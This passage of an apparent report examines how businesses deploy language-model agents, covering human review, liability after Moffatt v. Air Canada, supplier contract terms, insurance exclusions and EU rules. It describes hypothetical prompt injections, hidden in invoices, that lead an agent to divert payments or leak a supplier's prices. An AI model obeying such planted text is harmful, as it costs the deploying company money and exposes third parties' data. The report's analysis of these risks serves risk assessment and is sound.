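| Finance | Reconciliation or an audit, perhaps months later | Ledger entries yes, payments often not |
| Back office | Comparison with records, where they exist | Usually, until a decision takes effect |

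Pan and colleagues call coding agents a rare case because the code they write can be checked by compiling it and running tests. At the other extreme, the insurance agents in their study get feedback only when the company loses money or a patient has to wait for an approval.

Companies have automated a surprising amount of customer service, given that every message comes from an outsider. Pereira and colleagues describe a food delivery company that automated 90% to 95% of its customer service. At a technology company, 82% of requests no longer reach a member of staff, and the reported resolution rate is 71%. If both percentages refer to all requests, about one customer in nine got neither a person nor a solution. The company evidently accepts this, and one unanswered question does it little harm. An agent that can also grant refunds needs a firm limit on the amount, because customers have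 a reason to manipulate it.

Banking is a more cautious industry, but it uses the same technology. One large American bank has an assistant in its app that relies on an outside model. Before a customer's message leaves the bank, software replaces the names, account numbers and sums with invented ones. The model identifies what the customer wants and selects one of the bank's procedures, and the bank's software then restores the real details. If the model makes a mistake or is hijacked, it could pick the wrong procedure, but it never receives the real account number. The security work took years, although the bank can reuse most of it for later projects.

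Back-office work varies more than the table shows. The wholesaler can compare an invoice with an order, but an employer has no record of which job applicant deserved an interview. The law also sets limits in some fields, however good the model is. In the medical cases that Pereira and colleagues studied, a doctor has to approve every note the AI writes.

Productivity rose more where people checked less of the AI's work. The median gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30% where people approved its results. Pereira and colleagues warn that the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and they probably were. Companies are more willing to stop approving every result in work where errors do little harm, and such work may also be easier to automate. A company that stopped checking its medical notes could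 therefore not expect its gain to rise from 30% to 71%.

### A ban, a cost or a limit on autonomy

Prompt injection and unreliable accuracy have not led to a general ban on language models in business. More than half of the EU's large companies use some form of AI, and finance is ahead of most other industries. Some companies have surely rejected agents because of errors or attacks, but no official survey counts them. Companies come closer to banning particular actions, such as changing live systems without supervision or releasing unchecked payments.

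These weaknesses seem to limit how much companies let language models do on their own, as well as adding to costs through human review, restricted designs and years of security work. Cost alone doesn't explain why companies pay for a capable model and then limit it to ten steps or to reading. Companies adopt the models widely for work that a person will see before it takes effect, and let them act alone mainly where mistakes are easy to catch and undo. Adoption statistics barely reflect this limit, because a firm whose agent prepares payments and a firm whose agent releases them both count as users of AI.

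Unreliable accuracy is easing as a barrier to deployment faster than prompt injection is. A company can measure its agent's errors on its own work and give the agent a little more to do each time they fall, but it can't measure a future attacker's skill in the same way. It therefore has good reason not to let an agent that reads outsiders' text take irreversible actions, even after the agent has become excellent at its ordinary work.

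On this evidence, the wholesaler could reasonably let its agent do 19 of the 20 steps on each invoice, since a clerk can correct a wrong entry in the ledger. Errors in the last step, payment, are harder to correct, but having a clerk carefully check all 10,000 payments would use up most of the savings. The wholesaler would do better to have ordinary software release a payment when the amount matches the order and the delivery note and the account is already on file, and to send only the remaining invoices to a clerk.

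## Who pays when a deployed model fails

A company that lets an agent release payments on its own also has to decide whether it can afford the worst possible loss. Suppose that full automation would save the wholesaler $24,000 a year, but that once in a hundred years, on average, an attack would divert a batch of payments worth $1 million. The average loss would be $10,000 a year, so automation would still save $14,000 a year on average. But if the wholesaler had only $300,000 in reserve, a single attack would bankrupt it.

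Companies usually pass on the risk of a failure. The supplier of a faulty part may have to pay for the damage, or an insurer may cover it for a yearly premium. With a language model, the company often can't recover its losses from either, so even a very rare failure can be a good reason not to deploy the model when the average result is favourable.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's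 reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

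The principle is broad, but the ruling is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that the ruling did not come from a court. Liability also depended on negligence. Rivers found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The airline said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the ruling does not settle whether a well-written clause would have protected it. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Moffatt used it about three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

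Moffatt also had to show reasonable reliance on the answer. A customer who tricked a chatbot into promising a refund would find that difficult. A customer who received a false answer because of someone else's injection would have a much stronger case, and the outcome would probably depend on how carefully the company had protected the chatbot.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found that lawsuits about AI increased by 137% between 2024 and 2025. But patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, and another 10% concerned matters such as privacy and the misuse of personal data. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how courts would treat an agent that paid the wrong account.

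### The suppliers' terms

Standard contracts make it very difficult for a company that has to compensate a customer to recover the money from the model's supplier. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, with OpenAI's terms. Most of the OpenAI column comes from the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which a newer version has replaced. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to such contracts, indicates that the January 2026 version kept both the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims.

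| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | No warranty | No warranty, though the service must largely match its documentation |
| Who checks the output | The customer | The customer |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its inputs or prohibited uses | Claims about its content, its applications or breaches of the agreement |
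| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Cap on damages | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |

The caps don't apply to the indemnities, and the limits apply only as far as the law allows. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a wholesaler that accepts the contract online probably can't.

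At $0.10 per invoice, the wholesaler's agent costs $12,000 a year. Even if all of that went to the model's supplier, the cap would be $12,000, less than a quarter of one diverted payment of $50,000. Without review, the agent's ordinary errors cost $360,000 a year, 30 times the cap. To recover anything, the wholesaler would also have to show that the supplier had broken a promise, and the supplier never promised accuracy. The cap shrinks as token prices fall, but the potential loss does not, because it depends on what the customer lets the model do.

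OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including any payments. Customers must set suitable limits, review the agent's actions, monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank. This is sensible advice, but making it a contract term leaves customers responsible for the review that the agent was supposed to reduce.

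Neither supplier promises that its model will resist prompt injection. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to follow its own security measures. If it broke that promise, the customer could have claimed for indirect losses, but the cap on liability would still have applied. An injection might not count as a breach, though, because a model can follow instructions in a fraudulent invoice without anyone breaking into OpenAI's systems.

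An injection could leave a customer owing money to the model's supplier. Anthropic's customers have to defend the company against outsiders' claims related to the customers' inputs, which include everything they submit to the model. Suppose an injection hidden in an invoice made the wholesaler's agent leak another supplier's prices, and that supplier sued Anthropic. The invoice would count as the wholesaler's input, so Anthropic could argue that the wholesaler should pay for the defence, with no cap on the amount.

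A software firm that builds a product on someone else's model is responsible to its own customers when the model fails, but can recover little from the model's developer. Anthropic's terms also require the firm to warn users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently, even if the product's main selling point is that nobody needs to check the results.

Google and Microsoft also offer protection against intellectual property claims. Google Cloud covers claims over its training data and the output of many products if the customer follows responsible practices. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers to testing preview products unless Google permits more, with a long list of exceptions that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google's agent platform.

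Microsoft's copyright protection comes with conditions too. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, customers whose product has configurable safety systems must implement Microsoft's published safeguards to keep the protection. Customers also can't assume the protection will last. SAMexpert reports that Microsoft stopped covering Copilot Studio in June 2026 without announcing the change.

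Suppliers are evidently willing to take on a legal risk when they can assess it and customers insist. They choose the training data, so they know more about the copyright risk than any customer does. They know much less about what a mistake would cost, because the same model might write a birthday greeting for one customer and pay a million-dollar invoice for another.

### What insurers exclude

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

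Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the exclusions' definition of generative AI. It includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, so it would cover an invoice agent as well as a chatbot.

These exclusions hardly affect the wholesaler's main risk, which is a payment to the wrong account. Such a payment injures nobody and damages no property, so general liability insurance would not normally cover it anyway. Other policies are more relevant. Fenwick's *End Silent AI* explains that cyber insurance could cover data breaches involving AI, and that technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which software firms buy, could cover liability for faulty software. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that cyber or property insurance may cover a business interruption, for example when a logistics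 platform fails.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion that is more serious for software firms and their directors. It applies to errors-and-omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal, it removes cover for any use or development of AI, and even for failing to recognise that someone else's content came from AI. A software firm with this exclusion could be uninsured both when its AI agent makes a mistake and when a fraudster's AI-written document deceives it.

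Nobody has published a count of the insurers that use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording. She expected rapid adoption, but said its extent would become clear only as companies renewed their policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

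Some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium, because nearly every business now uses AI somewhere and strict exclusions could drive away customers. Fenwick reports that insurers are already defining their cover for AI more clearly, sometimes by expressly including it but more often by excluding it. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover a loss, but the policyholder might not find out until it makes a claim.

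### Many claims from one flaw

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent, as losses from warehouse fires usually are. But companies that use the same model share its flaws, including its weakness to particular injections. An update that makes the model misread a common type of invoice could affect thousands of them on the same day.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $50,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $500,000, so it could charge each company $50 plus a share of its own costs. If the losses are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in a year about once in 600 years.

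Now suppose that all the losses come from flaws in one shared model. In 19 years out of 20 nothing happens, and in the other year a flaw affects 2% of the companies. The average is still ten claims a year, but 200 arrive at once, costing $10 million. The insurer needs far more capital to survive that year, and it has to charge its clients for holding it.

For $n$ companies that each have a probability $p$ of a loss, the standard deviation of the number of claims, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is

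$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two companies' losses. With independent losses, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is about 3 claims. In the second case, $\rho$ is only about 0.02, but the standard deviation is about 44. Two companies' losses can therefore look almost unrelated while the total is dangerously unpredictable. Signing up more companies that use the same model doesn't solve the problem either, because the shared flaw would affect them too.

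An insurer can limit this danger by capping its total payout for any one flaw, or by spreading its clients across different models. But a cap leaves some of the clients' losses uncovered in the year when they need the insurance. Spreading clients across models is difficult when a few developers supply most of the market, and it helps less against attacks that work on several developers' models.

### Binding rules

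Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, including through inputs designed to cause a mistake, which seems to cover prompt injection. But the article sets no minimum score, so much depends on what "appropriate" means for a given use.

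The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the original compliance date of 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

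Even then, Article 15 will not cover most office work. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A system that scores job applications would generally count as high-risk, while an agent that pays invoices probably would not, although a successful attack on it could cost far more money.

Companies that use AI for any purpose already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and national authorities gained enforcement powers in August 2026. A company could meet part of this duty by teaching its clerks how injections work and which errors to look for, but training doesn't make the model more accurate.

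### Official advice

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* describes it as a guide for developers, vendors and operators. Unlike Article 15, the guide is not legally binding.

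TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes the main recommendation that, until security practices and evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the wholesaler, this would mean accepting a slower payment process if it made mistakes easier to undo. The advice applies to ordinary errors as well as attacks.

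Advice like this could still affect who pays. The ruling against Air Canada depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a court deciding the same question about an agent might consider what six government agencies recommended. A company that gave its agent unlimited payment powers after May 2026 would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### Should suppliers pay more?

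The Frontier Model Forum says developers, the companies that deploy agents, and users share responsibility for agent security. Under its members' contracts, however, the customer usually bears the loss when an injection succeeds, even though Anthropic and OpenAI can reduce injections across all their customers at once by improving their models.

The case for making suppliers pay is that it would give them a stronger reason to fix the weaknesses. Buyers can't easily judge how well a model resists prompt injection, as the conflicting benchmarks show, so a reassuring sales presentation may win as much business as a secure product. A supplier that had to pay for successful attacks would save money by preventing them, even if buyers didn't notice the difference.

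Attack success rates fell sharply during 2026, even though standard contracts left most losses with customers. Suppliers had other reasons to improve, including protecting their reputations and selling agents that could do more. Making suppliers liable could still help, because rates might have fallen faster with liability and some developers' models remained easy to hijack.

The opposing view is that more liability would raise prices and so slow useful adoption. This is convincing for ordinary errors. The wholesaler's errors cost an average of $3 per invoice, so a supplier that covered them all would have to add at least $3 to the price of a $0.10 service. Customers who only wanted help drafting letters might pay part of that. The wholesaler would also have less reason to check invoices against its own records, which the supplier can't do for it.

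A supplier could cover losses from attacks more easily than losses from ordinary errors. If the wholesaler loses $50,000 to an injection once in ten years, the average cost is about four cents per invoice, which a supplier could add to the price without losing many customers. The wholesaler would also gain much more from passing on this risk, because it can budget for a steady $30,000 a month in errors but may not survive a sudden large theft.

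Uncertainty about liability probably slows adoption, whoever ends up paying. Many of the EU firms that decided against AI gave unclear legal consequences as a reason. A company can plan for a loss it knows it will bear, for example by limiting payments, but planning is harder when no court has interpreted an exclusion or a standard has not been published.

Microsoft's copyright commitment suggests a compromise. A supplier could cover losses from prompt injection up to a fixed amount, on condition that the customer used the recommended safeguards and limited the payments its agent could make. Both sides would then have a reason to prevent attacks. But the supplier would face the same danger as an insurer, and on a larger scale, because all its customers use its models and one successful attack could lead to thousands of claims in a week.
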